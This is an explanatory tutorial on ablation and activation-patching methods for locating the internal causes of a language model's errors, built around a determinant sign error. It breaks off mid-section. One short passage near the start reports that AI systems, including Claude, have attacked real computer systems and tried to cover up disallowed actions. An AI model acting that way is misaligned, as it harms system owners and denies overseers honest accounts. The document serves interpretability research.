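# Ablating attention heads and residual-stream directions to find what causes a language model's error

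## The parts of a transformer and what removing one can show

Ablation is a method for finding which internal part of a language model causes a behaviour. A researcher runs the model twice on the same input, overwriting the output of one part in the second run, and compares the results. When the behaviour is an error, the comparison shows whether the error shrinks, grows or stays the same.

In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) describe a suitable error. They asked Qwen-2.5-72B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, for the determinant of a 4×4 matrix, which is a single number computed from the sixteen entries by a fixed rule of products and alternating signs. The model answered 323, but the correct value is 83. At one place it wrote a minus sign where the rule requires a plus. Every product and sum in its written solution was correct,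 including those that followed from the wrong sign. The written solution does not show what inside the network gave the minus sign a higher score than the plus sign there.

AI companies now face similar questions about much more serious failures. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has an interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team has moved from a long-term effort to decompose whole networks to work that should help safety within about 18 months. One current focus is finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up disallowed actions. Another is that a model's written reasoning may become a poorer guide to the causes of its behaviour, since Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better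 than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

### From text to a score for the next token

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A token can be a word, a piece of a word or a single character such as a minus sign. For each token, the model looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers, several thousand long in a large model. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position.

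A stack of layers then updates the vectors. Llama-3.3-70B, for instance, has 80 layers. Each layer contains an attention block and a block that researchers call an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), and each block takes the current vectors as input and adds its output to them. If x is the residual stream on entry to a layer, then

x after attention = x + attention(x)

x after the MLP = x after attention + MLP(x after attention)

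A block can remove earlier content from the residual stream only by adding a vector that cancels it. The stream's final value is therefore the sum of the starting vector and everything the blocks added. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for finding and altering the parts of language models, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress that this additive structure lets researchers divide a prediction into contributions from individual components.

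Only attention moves information from one token position to another. Each attention block has several heads that work in parallel. GPT-2 small, for example, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 in all. For a given position, a head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, with the weights adding up to one, and uses them to average vectors derived from those positions. The layer's output projection, a fixed matrix, turns the results of all the heads into a vector of the residual stream's length. This step is linear, so the output is a sum with a separate contribution from each head. In the determinant problem, the correct sign of a term depends on which column the term comes from, so some head presumably carries information about the column forward to the position where the model writes the sign.

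An MLP block processes each position separately. Each of its neurons multiplies a fixed vector by the neuron's activation, a number that depends on the input, and adds the result to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). An inactive neuron therefore adds almost nothing.

Most models complicate this simple sum by normalising the vector before each block and once more at the end. In the common version, RMSNorm, the model divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned constant. Removing a large term from the sum usually makes the divisor smaller, which gives the remaining terms more weight.

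After the last layer, the model multiplies the normalised vector at the current position by a final matrix, the unembedding, to get one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Each logit is the dot product of the normalised vector and a vector that belongs to the token, which means the model multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities, whose ratios depend only on the differences between logits. If one token's logit is higher than another's by d, the first token is e^d times as probable as the second. For example, a minus sign whose logit is 1.5 higher than the plus sign's is about 4.5 times as probable.

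Besides heads and MLP layers, researchers ablate directions in the residual stream, which belong to no single component. A direction is a vector of length one, and its dot product with the residual stream measures how much of that direction is present. If the stream held only two numbers, (2, 1), and the direction were (0.6, 0.8), the amount would be 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Researchers look for directions because models appear to encode more properties than their vectors have entries. Zhang and colleagues explain that networks can do this by assigning the properties to directions that are nearly at right angles. For example, a dozen layers might contribute to one direction that represents "the next sign is a minus".

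### Changing one value and comparing

A counterfactual intervention keeps the input fixed, changes one internal value and lets the model compute everything that depends on that value afresh. For the determinant error, the input consists of the problem and the model's own solution up to the wrong sign. The new value may be zero, an average over many inputs or a value from a run on another input, and the choice can alter the result. Researchers also choose a measure of the output, F, and define the effect of the intervention as

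effect = F(with the intervention) − F(without it)

Let F be the logit of the minus sign minus the logit of the plus sign. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ordinary run gives 6.0 for the minus sign and 4.5 for the plus sign, so F is 1.5. A researcher overwrites the output of one head, and the logits become 5.1 and 5.3. F is now −0.2, and the model writes the correct plus sign. The effect is the change in F, −0.2 − 1.5 = −1.7. If overwriting a different head lowers F to 1.2, the effect is −0.3. That head contributed to the error, but the model still writes the minus sign without it.

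Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that one can run a language model on the same sentence under any intervention. Medical researchers, by contrast, cannot observe the same patient both with and without a drug, so they compare groups of patients. With a language model, one can directly observe the effect of removing a head on a single input, but it takes many inputs to learn whether the head has the same effect on others.

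### Necessary parts and sufficient parts

Researchers use interventions to test whether a part is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour. To test necessity, they remove the part and see whether the behaviour disappears. To test sufficiency, they insert the part's activation into a run that lacks the behaviour and see whether it appears. A part can pass either test and fail the other.

Suppose the model wrongly writes a minus sign whenever its heads together add more than 3 to the minus sign's lead, and two heads contribute. If each adds 2, the total is 4 and the error occurs. Removing either head leaves 2 and prevents the error, so both heads are necessary. Neither is sufficient, because inserting one head's output into a run where neither is active also adds only 2. If each head instead adds 4, either one produces the error alone, so each is sufficient. Neither is necessary in this case,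 because the error still occurs when only one is removed.

If two heads do the same job, a researcher who ablates them one at a time will find that neither looks important, even when together they cause the error. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, a review of work on attention heads, raise this as a problem for any definition of importance that treats components as independent. Agarwal and colleagues encountered the problem in practice. In most of their models, removing the part of a single layer's output that concerned the sign changed little, but in some of those models the wrong sign's lead collapsed when they removed it from five layers together.

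A positive result in a necessity test can be misread in a different way, because some parts are necessary for almost anything the model does. For example, if an ablation destroys the model's record of the matrix entries, the sign error will probably disappear, but the model will also lose the information it needs to compute the determinant.

### Total effect and direct effect

When a researcher overwrites a head's output, later components receive a different input and may produce different outputs. The total effect on the logits includes these later changes. The direct effect includes only what travels from the head straight to the logits along the residual stream. To measure it, the researcher holds every later component at its output from the original run.

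The direct and total effects of removing a head can differ greatly. Suppose that a head adds 2.0 to the lead of the minus sign, and that a later MLP layer responds to the head's output by adding −1.3. Removing the head takes away the 2.0, which is a direct effect of −2.0. The MLP layer then no longer adds −1.3, which raises the lead by 1.3, so the total effect is −0.7.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, compared the direct and total effects of removing each layer of a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. Their prompts called for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since removing a layer should also disrupt whatever later layers build on its output. For most layers and prompts the total effect was smaller, and the two effects were only weakly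 correlated except in the late layers. Later layers had changed their outputs in ways that offset the loss. A claim that a layer matters for an answer is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which effect the researcher measured.

Both ablation and this vocabulary are older than language models. McGrath and colleagues note the parallel with lesion studies, a standard method in neuroscience, in which researchers infer what a brain region does from the abilities an animal or patient loses when the region is damaged. The distinction between direct and indirect effects comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics. In its textbook example, a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug therefore has a direct effect on the disease through its own chemistry and an indirect effect through the aspirin, which is called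 the mediator.

Vig and colleagues applied this analysis to language models in a study of gender bias, treating neurons and attention heads as the mediators. Given "The nurse said that", GPT-2 assigned a probability of 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. They defined an effect as the proportional change in this ratio, so the total effect of the swap was 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To measure how much of such an effect passes through a given head, they kept the original sentence and gave that head alone the attention weights it would have had after the swap. On one set of test sentences for GPT-2 small, changing 10 well-chosen heads had as large an effect as changing all 144. Vig and colleagues use "direct effect" for the part of the input change's effect that bypasses the head under study. Most ablation studies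 intervene on the head instead, and use the term for the part of that intervention's effect that bypasses later components.

### Readouts that only observe

Researchers usually inspect a model's internals before they intervene on them. Attention weights proved an unreliable guide to which tokens matter to the answer, though early studies of transformers used them that way. Kadem and Zheng recount that other researchers found very different attention weights that gave identical predictions, and high-weight tokens that they could delete with little effect. Such findings led to the first studies that removed heads outright. Two other readouts remain in wide use, and both rely on the residual stream being a sum.

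The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to the residual stream after an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers. Applying it after each layer gives a set of logits per layer, so a researcher can track one token's lead over another through the network. Agarwal and colleagues did this for the sign errors they studied and found that the wrong sign's lead usually peaked in the last quarter of the layers.

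The lens is reliable only when an intermediate vector is already in a format the unembedding can decode, which may not be true early in the network. In some of the Qwen cases, the lens showed the largest lead for the minus sign before any layer had run. That lead came from the stored vector of the preceding token and collapsed in the middle layers. The model's choice of sign settled only at 95–99% of its depth. Newer readouts are designed to translate intermediate vectors more faithfully. The Jacobian lens uses a linear map for each layer, derived from the average sensitivity of later activations to earlier ones. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report a refined version that more reliably picks out the intermediate quantities in a model's reasoning. These methods improve on the original lens, but they still only observe activations and don't test which ones cause the output.

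Direct logit attribution (DLA) splits the logit difference between two tokens into contributions from individual components, instead of using the running total at each layer. It takes the vector that one component added, divides it by the normalisation factor from the actual run, and computes its dot product with the difference between the two tokens' unembedding vectors. Since the divisor is fixed, the contributions add up to the logit difference. A lead of 1.5 for the minus sign might consist of 0.2 from the starting vector, 2.0 from one head, −1.3 from a later MLP layer and 0.6 from everything else. McGrath and colleagues show that a component's score is its direct effect, which excludes how later components would respond if that component's output were different.

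*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes a small four-layer model in which one first-layer head adds a vector that six third-layer heads largely erase, by adding about 90% of it with the opposite sign. Hiding the first head's output from those six stopped most of the erasure. Direct logit attribution (DLA) counts the vector and its erasure as separate contributions, so it can give the first head a misleadingly large score when little of its vector remains at the output.

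Janiak and colleagues then constructed prompts to expose the fault. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and DLA gives the head substantial credit for preferring "bottom" to "top". They replaced the input of that head alone with unrelated text 300 times. Its score hardly moved, so the head could not have been using the cupboard, or anything else in the sentence, to arrive at "bottom". The same replacement greatly changed the scores of the other heads that DLA ranked highest. This is one head in one small model, and DLA was evidently informative about the others, but the exception could be identified only by replacing the heads' inputs, not from the DLA ranking.

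Agarwal and colleagues' DLA scores pointed to a handful of late MLP layers as the source of the wrong sign. They call this evidence correlational and go on to ablate the layers. Starting with DLA also saves compute. For each input, DLA scores all the components from a single run of the model, whereas ablating them one at a time requires a further run for each component. Researchers can use DLA to shortlist components and then ablate only those.

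## Defining the error and measuring a change in it

An ablation study of an error starts with a collection of wrong answers that share the same mistake. If half of them contain a wrong sign and the other half a wrong product, a head that causes only the sign errors will show half its true effect on average. To collect sign errors, Agarwal and colleagues had each model solve many problems at temperature 0, where a model always outputs its highest-scoring token. They compared the final answers with exact ones from algebra software. A language model then read each failed solution to find the first wrong value, since later values may be wrong only because they depend on it. They counted a case as a sign error if this value had the right magnitude but the wrong sign. A second language model could reject a case, and a person settled the ambiguous ones.

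Researchers next locate the error in each solution. Agarwal and colleagues had a language model mark the wrong sign and copy ten characters from either side of it, and a script checked that the marked character was that sign. Researchers then convert the character position to a token position. They can easily be off by one, because a transformer scores each token at the position of the token before it. Intervening at the error site means changing activations at that preceding token. For example, if the wrong minus sign follows a closing bracket, its score comes from the residual stream at the bracket.

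The measure of the error usually compares the wrong token with the right one. If the error is a wrong sign, these are minus and plus, but a factual question has many possible wrong answers. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) compares the dataset's answer with the highest-scoring other token in the run without interventions, and keeps both tokens fixed under every intervention. Choosing the highest-scoring alternative again after each ablation would mean measuring different heads against different alternatives.

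The collection also needs correct answers for comparison. A correct solution contains no wrong sign, so Agarwal and colleagues picked a sign that the model had written correctly at the same kind of step. If removing a head weakens the minus sign as much in these solutions as in the wrong ones, the head favours minus signs whether or not they are errors.

### Replaying the error or generating a new answer

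Researchers usually test an error by feeding the model the problem and its own solution up to the error site, overwriting the activation under test and recording the scores for the next token. This replay is called teacher forcing because the model receives a fixed text and does not build on new choices of its own. In *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (2026), for example, the model first generates a solution, always taking the top token, and then processes exactly those tokens again in a single pass. Apart from rounding differences, the second pass reproduces the internal states of the first. A replay with nothing ablated can confirm that the wrong token still ranks first, so that any further difference is due to the intervention.

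Replay can show what made the model write the wrong token after that text, but it can't show that the model would otherwise have solved the problem, because it might make another mistake a few lines later. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, similarly warns beginners that a model may predict the next token well when given the correct text so far and still fail when it has to write the whole answer alone.

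The alternative is free generation, in which the intervention stays on while the model writes a new answer. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) reports steering five models this way, each along a direction in its activations, starting at the first token of the answer. One model's average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks fell from 67.6% to 25.6%, while another's fell only from 63.3% to 62.1%. These figures measure the effect on the whole task. They cannot be used to identify which step went wrong, because the new answer can differ from the original from the first token, and there is then no matching error site to compare.

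Long answers make free generation harder to score. Agarwal and colleagues tried it on a small number of cases, and the results agreed with replay. But the solutions ran to between 1,000 and 1,500 tokens, and under strong interventions they often ended without a final answer that a program could read. Their main results therefore come from replay. A compromise is to replay the text, intervene only at the error site, and then let the model finish without intervention, which shows whether the local repair leads to a correct answer.

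### What to measure

Suppose that the wrong token leads the right one by 3.0 logits in one case, and that ablating a head cuts the lead to 0.6. In a second case the ablation turns a lead of 0.5 into −0.1. If the two tokens share practically all the probability, the common measures give these results:

| Measure | Lead falls from 3.0 to 0.6 | Lead falls from 0.5 to −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in logit difference | −2.4 | −0.6 |
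| Probability of the right token | 4.7% to 35.4% | 37.8% to 52.5% |
| Change in its log-probability | +2.01 | +0.33 |
| KL divergence from the ordinary run | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| Flip | no | yes |

Ablating the head has four times as much effect in the first case, where it removes 80% of the wrong token's lead, yet only the second case counts as a flip. Accuracy has the same weakness. On a set containing only errors, accuracy starts at 0%, and it would stay there after the ablation if every case were like the first. On a set of correct answers, an ablation could cut the right token's lead from 8 logits to 3 in every case and leave accuracy at 100%. Both measures change only when a case crosses the tie between the two tokens. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) add in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a threshold can also exaggerate a component's importance. When many components contribute,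 the one that happens to push the model across the threshold may look like the only one that matters.

They still consider accuracy suitable for confirming a finished explanation, which means checking whether the model now gets the answer right. They trust the logit difference most for the search itself. Components add vectors to the residual stream, so a head can easily add a fixed amount to a logit difference, but its effect on a probability also depends on what the other components add. In their example, adding 2 to a logit raises the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The logit difference also cancels any effect that raises both tokens' logits equally, such as that of a head that favours any sign over a digit.

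When the wrong token's lead shrinks, it may mean that the right token gained or only that the wrong one lost. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that indiscriminate damage to the model pushes its predictions towards uniform. Because the wrong token starts ahead in an error case, its lead can shrink from this damage alone. They recommend also looking at each token's log-probability separately. The right token's log-probability is informative about an error, but it also rises when an unrelated token's probability falls, and it hardly changes once the right token is close to certain.

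KL divergence compares the whole distribution over the vocabulary. If P is the distribution in the ordinary run and Q the one after the ablation, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) ln(P(t)/Q(t)),

summed over all tokens t. It is zero when the distributions match and positive otherwise, so it records that the prediction changed without recording whether it improved. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) gets round this with a directional version, which subtracts the patched run's divergence from one reference run from its divergence from the other. In that study of how models refuse requests, the directional version and the logit difference gave similar results.

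The total distance that the logits move is a simpler measure of overall change, but a poor substitute. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) shows that this distance counts every pair of tokens equally, and nearly all pairs involve tokens that the model would never write. A large movement among those tokens barely changes the prediction.

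### Building the counterfactual input

Patching replaces a value with one from a run on a second input, so the result depends on how the two inputs differ. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that respond to the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation locates those that respond to the language. Patching does not reveal parts that respond identically to both prompts, such as any that only detect a statement of fact.

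The two inputs should also have the same number of tokens. Patching copies a vector from one run into the same position in the other, and an extra token early in one prompt would shift every later word. In a matrix, replacing 4 with −4 may add a token, but replacing −3 with −4 normally doesn't. Software may not catch a mismatch. The patching tool in *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying the models that score answers during training, cuts the longer activation to the shorter length and copies position by position, even if the words no longer line up.

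In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda uses a pair of prompts that meets both conditions. The first is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the correct next word is "Mary". The second ends with "Mary gave the bag to" instead, so the correct next word is "John". Nanda recommends patching each prompt into the other and averaging the results, which cancels GPT-2 small's fixed bias towards "John", the more common name. That bias is about 1 logit, a third of the typical logit difference on this task.

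With a matched pair, researchers can express an effect as a share of the gap between the two runs. They usually call the run with the right answer "clean" and the other "corrupted". If F is the right token's logit minus the wrong token's, then

recovery = (F patched − F corrupted) / (F clean − F corrupted).

*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) averages this formula over 200 pairs for a small transformer trained on a problem in number theory. A value of 0 means patching changed nothing, and 1 means it restored the clean result. Suppose the wrong token leads by 3.0 in the error run, the right token leads by 2.0 in the clean run, and patching cuts the wrong token's lead to 0.6. Recovery is then (−0.6 + 3.0) / (2.0 + 3.0) = 0.48.

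The formula becomes unstable when the clean and corrupted runs barely differ. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) studied the same ratio for circuits, which are sets of components meant to account for a behaviour. Circuits that did well on average sometimes scored very badly on a single prompt. They traced the worst scores largely to prompts where the full model's output changed little between the two inputs, which makes the denominator small. Reporting the change in logits beside the ratio guards against this.

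### How much the choices matter

In 2023 researchers disagreed about how to produce the corrupted run and how to score the result. Some studies had added random noise to the vectors of the key tokens, while others had replaced those tokens with similar ones, such as the name of a different landmark. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) tested the main options on models of up to 6 billion parameters.

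For factual recall, Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of prompts with equal token counts and different answers. They restored groups of five neighbouring MLP layers in GPT-2 XL at the last token of the subject. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, as an earlier study had found. With token replacement, the peak largely disappeared. Across different group sizes, noise gave peaks two to five times as high as token replacement did. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, though, token replacement gave the sharper result.

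They also patched individual heads in GPT-2 small on prompts like the one about John and Mary. Other researchers had already identified the heads the model uses for this task, including "name movers", which attend to a name from the last position and raise its logit. In ordinary runs, the name movers gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. After noise, they split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21, so the noise had disrupted the heads as well as removing the information. Restoring the heads that normally guide the name movers brought recovery to 1.04 after token replacement but only to 0.49 after noise. Zhang and Nanda treat these results as tentative evidence that noise puts a model in an off-distribution state, and recommend token replacement wherever suitable tokens exist.

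The choice of score also affected which heads Zhang and Nanda identified as important. They counted a head as important if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads. Head 11.10 (head 10 in layer 11, counting from zero) works against the right name. Under token replacement, it met this threshold when they measured the logit difference but not when they measured probability. The right name's probability in the corrupted run was already down to 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that, and a head had to lower it by at least 0.027 to count. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability fell to 0.0005. They could then identify neither of the two heads known to oppose the right name using probability, but could still identify both using the logit difference. Any study of errors risks the same problem, because the right token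 often starts with almost no probability.

The choice of names to replace also changed the outcome. Replacing the second "John" missed at least two of the three name movers under every measure, while replacing the two names in the first clause revealed all three under most measures.

Later studies have found closer agreement between measures. In *Weight Patching* (2026), KL divergence and a score based on an internal vector identified nearly the same heads. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) scored one patch on three measures. The patch closed 42% of the gap in how often the top token matched a reference run, 46% of the gap in the overlap of the top five tokens, and 60% of the gap in KL divergence. The patch helped on all three measures, but by different amounts, so "60% recovered" would mean little without the name of the measure.

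Sensitivity to the prompts has proved harder to remove. Wu and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement, using several sentence templates. The templates fell into two groups, and the circuits from one group shared almost nothing with those from the other. A head that matters for one wording may therefore be irrelevant for another, and collecting more cases with the same wording will not reveal this difference.

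### Splitting the cases before the search

Searching through many components produces large measured effects by chance. Suppose none of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small affects an error, and each head's measured average effect is off by a random amount, typically 0.1 logits. The highest of the 144 averages will be around 0.26 logits, but that head's expected effect on new cases is zero. The risk is even greater with directions. With 200 cases and vectors of 5,000 entries, some direction will almost always perfectly separate the errors from the correct answers, even if those labels are random.

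Researchers therefore split the cases before selecting heads, directions and strengths of intervention. They make these selections on the discovery cases and measure the final effect only on the held-out cases. Splitting afterwards does not help, because the held-out cases have already influenced the selection. Agarwal and colleagues used a separate batch of new problems and compared the matrices entry by entry to find duplicates. Removing the duplicates eliminated 59 of Qwen's 206 errors in the held-out batch. They allowed themselves to restart a held-out run after a technical crash, but not because they disliked the result.

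*Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a study of heads that copy repeated names, uses three separate sets of prompts. The first is for choosing the heads, which then stay fixed. The second, which contains no repeated names, provides the average activations that replace the heads' outputs, and the third is for measuring the effect. Without this separation, names or sentence templates that influenced the choice of heads or the replacement values could also inflate the measured effect.

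## Choosing what replaces the removed activation

When a researcher ablates a head, the later layers still receive a vector from it, even if that vector is all zeros. The measured effect therefore depends on the replacement value as well as the head. In the formulas below, h(x) is the activation being tested on input x, x′ is another input drawn at random, and c(x) is the counterfactual input paired with x. M(x) is the model's ordinary output, and M(x, a) is its output when a replaces h(x). L measures how far apart two outputs are, usually by KL divergence.

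| Replacement | Value put in place of h(x) | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Does the model need anything from this part, including what it adds on every input? |
| Mean | average of h(x′) over a set of inputs | Does the model need what varies in this part between those inputs? |
| Counterfactual mean | average of h(c(x′)) | Does the model need what sets this activation apart from a typical counterfactual one? |
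| Resampling | h(x′) for one random x′ | Does the output hold up when this part carries information about a different input? |
| Paired counterfactual | h(c(x)) | Does this part carry the feature that differs between x and c(x)? |
| Gaussian noise | h(x) + ε, with ε drawn from a normal distribution | How sensitive is the output to the exact value of this part? |
| Optimal constant | the a that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x)) | How well could the model do with no information from this part? |

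*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls an ablation total if the replacement carries no information about the current input. Adding noise and substituting the activation from a paired counterfactual prompt are both partial ablations. The counterfactual prompt shares most of its words with the original, so its activation still contains much of the same information, which is usually what the researcher wants. Noise is added to the original activation, so the original signal remains in the sum. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues) warns that noise may have no effect on an activation much larger than itself. The noise experiments described earlier added noise to the vectors of the input tokens instead.

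### What zero removes and the mean leaves

Suppose a head writes 4, 6, 5 and 5 along some direction on four inputs, an average of 5. A later layer subtracts 5 from each value and adds the result to the minus sign's lead over the plus sign, so the head contributes −1, +1, 0 and 0 to the lead.

Mean ablation replaces all four values with 5, so every contribution becomes 0. The lead changes by 1 logit on the first two inputs and stays the same on the others, an average absolute change of 0.5. Zero ablation also removes the constant 5, but the later layer still subtracts 5, so every contribution becomes −5. The lead falls by 4, 6, 5 and 5 logits, an average of 5, which makes the head look ten times as important as under mean ablation. If all four cases were sign errors, a researcher might conclude that the head had caused them, when the ablation had only disrupted a later layer that relies on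 the constant.

Resampling changes a value by 1 on average if each value is equally likely to be replaced by any of the other three. The average change is larger than under mean ablation because the replacement varies as well as the original value.

The mean can also mislead in the opposite way, by hiding a head that causes the errors. Suppose that no later layer subtracts anything, so the head's outputs of 4, 6, 5 and 5 add directly to the minus sign's lead and cause the four errors. On correct solutions the same head writes about 1. If we replace its output with the mean over the errors, it still adds 5 to the lead and looks harmless. Using the mean over correct solutions instead cuts the lead by 4 on average. Resampling has the same weakness if the replacement values come from other cases of the same error. The result therefore depends as much on which inputs supply the replacement as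 on the formula.

### Deleting information and inserting it

The average of a head's outputs need not resemble any of them. If a head writes −5 and +5 equally often, its mean is 0, a value that later layers never receive from it in ordinary use. Substituting that mean puts the model in an off-distribution state, where its behaviour may be poor evidence of how it normally works. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports that Chan and colleagues preferred resampling because they argued that both zero and the mean take the model too far from activations that can actually occur.

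A resampled value is a real activation, but it can still be impossible in combination with the model's other activations. Li and Janson point out that a neuron's value can often be worked out almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer. Changing one part and leaving the rest alone therefore nearly always creates a combination the model would not produce. They consider it more useful to separate two ways a replacement can harm the output: deletion, which removes information the model was using, and spoofing, which inserts misleading information. The misleading information either makes the model treat the input as a different one or contradicts what other parts still carry.

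In the determinant problem, a head might carry the fact that a term comes from column 3. Replacing its output with one from a column-2 term removes that fact and inserts a false one. If the later layers rely on this head alone, they will compute the sign for column 2, and every activation may look normal. If a second head still carries "column 3", the later layers receive a contradiction that never occurred in training.

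Li and Janson want to measure the effect of deletion alone. In their method, optimal ablation, they use gradient descent from the mean to search for the constant replacement that does the least average damage over a set of inputs. No total ablation, in which the replacement is chosen independently of the input, can do less damage on average. If the replacement is random, its expected damage is an average over the constants it might take, and each of those does at least as much damage as the best constant. Li and Janson attribute any damage beyond this minimum to spoofing, since the best constant carries no more information about the input than the other replacements.

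They tested this on GPT-2 small with prompts like the one about John and Mary, ablating each attention head and MLP layer separately. For the median component, the damage under optimal ablation was 33.0% of that under mean ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 11.1% of that under zero ablation. By their reasoning, spoofing accounts for about two-thirds of the typical mean-ablation effect and nearly nine-tenths of the zero-ablation effect. The method also changed how components ranked by importance. The ranking from optimal ablation had a correlation of 0.91 with the ranking from paired counterfactuals, compared with 0.83 for mean ablation and resampling and 0.59 for zero ablation.

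The differences persisted when they ablated many parts together. They searched for circuits of 1,000 connections between components and ablated everything else. The best circuit under optimal ablation had 32% lower loss than the best under paired counterfactuals, 62% lower than the best under mean ablation, and 88% lower than the best under resampling.

They also repeated the noise experiment on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, replacing the noise with an optimal constant. The experiment tests which groups of five neighbouring attention layers bring back the right answer when restored at the last token. With noise, the best group recovered 20.2% of the lost probability, while groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered 7.0% on average. With the optimal constant, these figures were 42.6% and 1.7%, so the important layers stood out far more clearly.

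Li and Janson acknowledge that some parts of the model may have no neutral value, in which case even the best constant inserts some information. The search may also find a constant that activates a mechanism the model doesn't normally use for the task, though they think this is unlikely when the task is complex.

The search is also risky when studying errors, because it favors constants that preserve the model's own output, which is the wrong answer. If the wrong token is a minus sign in every case, the best constant may be one that pushes for a minus sign regardless of the input. The head that caused the errors would then seem unnecessary. Such a constant would score worse if the dataset also included correct solutions and errors in which the model wrongly wrote a plus sign.

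### The two directions of patching

With a counterfactual input, a researcher can replace an activation in the original run with the one from the counterfactual run, or put the original activation into the counterfactual run. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first noising and the second denoising, assuming that the original run shows the behaviour of interest. In an error study that behaviour is the error, so "noising" would mean inserting an activation from a run that gets the answer right, which makes the terms more confusing than a plain description.

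Replacing a part's activation in the run with the error tests whether that part is necessary for the error. Copying its activation from that run into one without the error tests whether it is sufficient. The two tests can give opposite results. If heads A and B both carry a signal towards the wrong token in the first run and neither does in the second, the results depend on how the signals combine. In an AND arrangement, the error needs both signals, so removing one prevents the error but adding only one does not cause it. In an OR arrangement, either signal is enough, so adding one causes the error but removing only one does not prevent it.

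| Run | A | B | Error under AND | Error under OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
| Original, with A's counterfactual value | 0 | 1 | no | yes |
| Original, with B's counterfactual value | 1 | 0 | no | yes |
| Counterfactual | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| Counterfactual, with A's original value | 1 | 0 | no | yes |
| Counterfactual, with B's original value | 0 | 1 | no | yes |

Overwriting values in the original run reveals the two heads only under AND, while patching in the reverse direction reveals them only under OR. Heimersheim and Nanda expect AND arrangements where a later head depends on an earlier one, and OR arrangements where heads work in parallel, as when a backup head takes over from an ablated one.

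An automated search can also miss a component because of the order in which it tests them. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes a search that starts from the counterfactual run and restores the original values one by one. Suppose the error requires both A and B (an AND arrangement). Restoring A alone changes nothing, so the search discards A but leaves its value restored. Restoring B then produces the error, and the search reports only B. If it had started with B, it would have reported only A. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) proposes running the search in both directions and combining the results, to recover all the components in both AND and OR arrangements.

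The depth of a component also affects what a positive result means. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together by raising the logit of "Prize". The counterfactual prompts are random words. Putting counterfactual values into the original run shows that the head, the neuron and the vectors of both words are all necessary. When original values are put into the counterfactual run instead, only the neuron restores "Prize", because its value already reflects the earlier steps of the original run. Restoring a late component can therefore reproduce an error that began much earlier.

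### Zeroing heads compared with patching them

Zeroing and patching can also identify different heads. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, combined the two in a study of Pythia-410M, a small open model with 24 layers of 16 heads each. Each prompt contained 200 letters, all B or C, followed by 50 As and a request to choose "various" or "successful". Neither word was correct. Raising the number of Bs from 50 to 150 shifted the logit difference between the words, and they searched for the heads that caused this shift.

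Let Δ be the shift in the ordinary model and Δ₀ the shift that remains after zeroing a set of heads. Let Γ be the change that results from giving those heads their average outputs from prompts with the other number of Bs. Then

removal = 1 − |Δ₀| / |Δ|

recovery = 1 − |Δ − Γ| / |Δ|.

If Δ is 2.0 and zeroing leaves a shift of 0.5, removal is 0.75. If patching moves the logit difference by 2.6, recovery is 0.7 because the score penalises overshooting. Li and colleagues patched from many Bs to few and from few to many, then averaged the two recovery scores.

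They then chose sets of up to 12 heads, giving different weights to the two scores:

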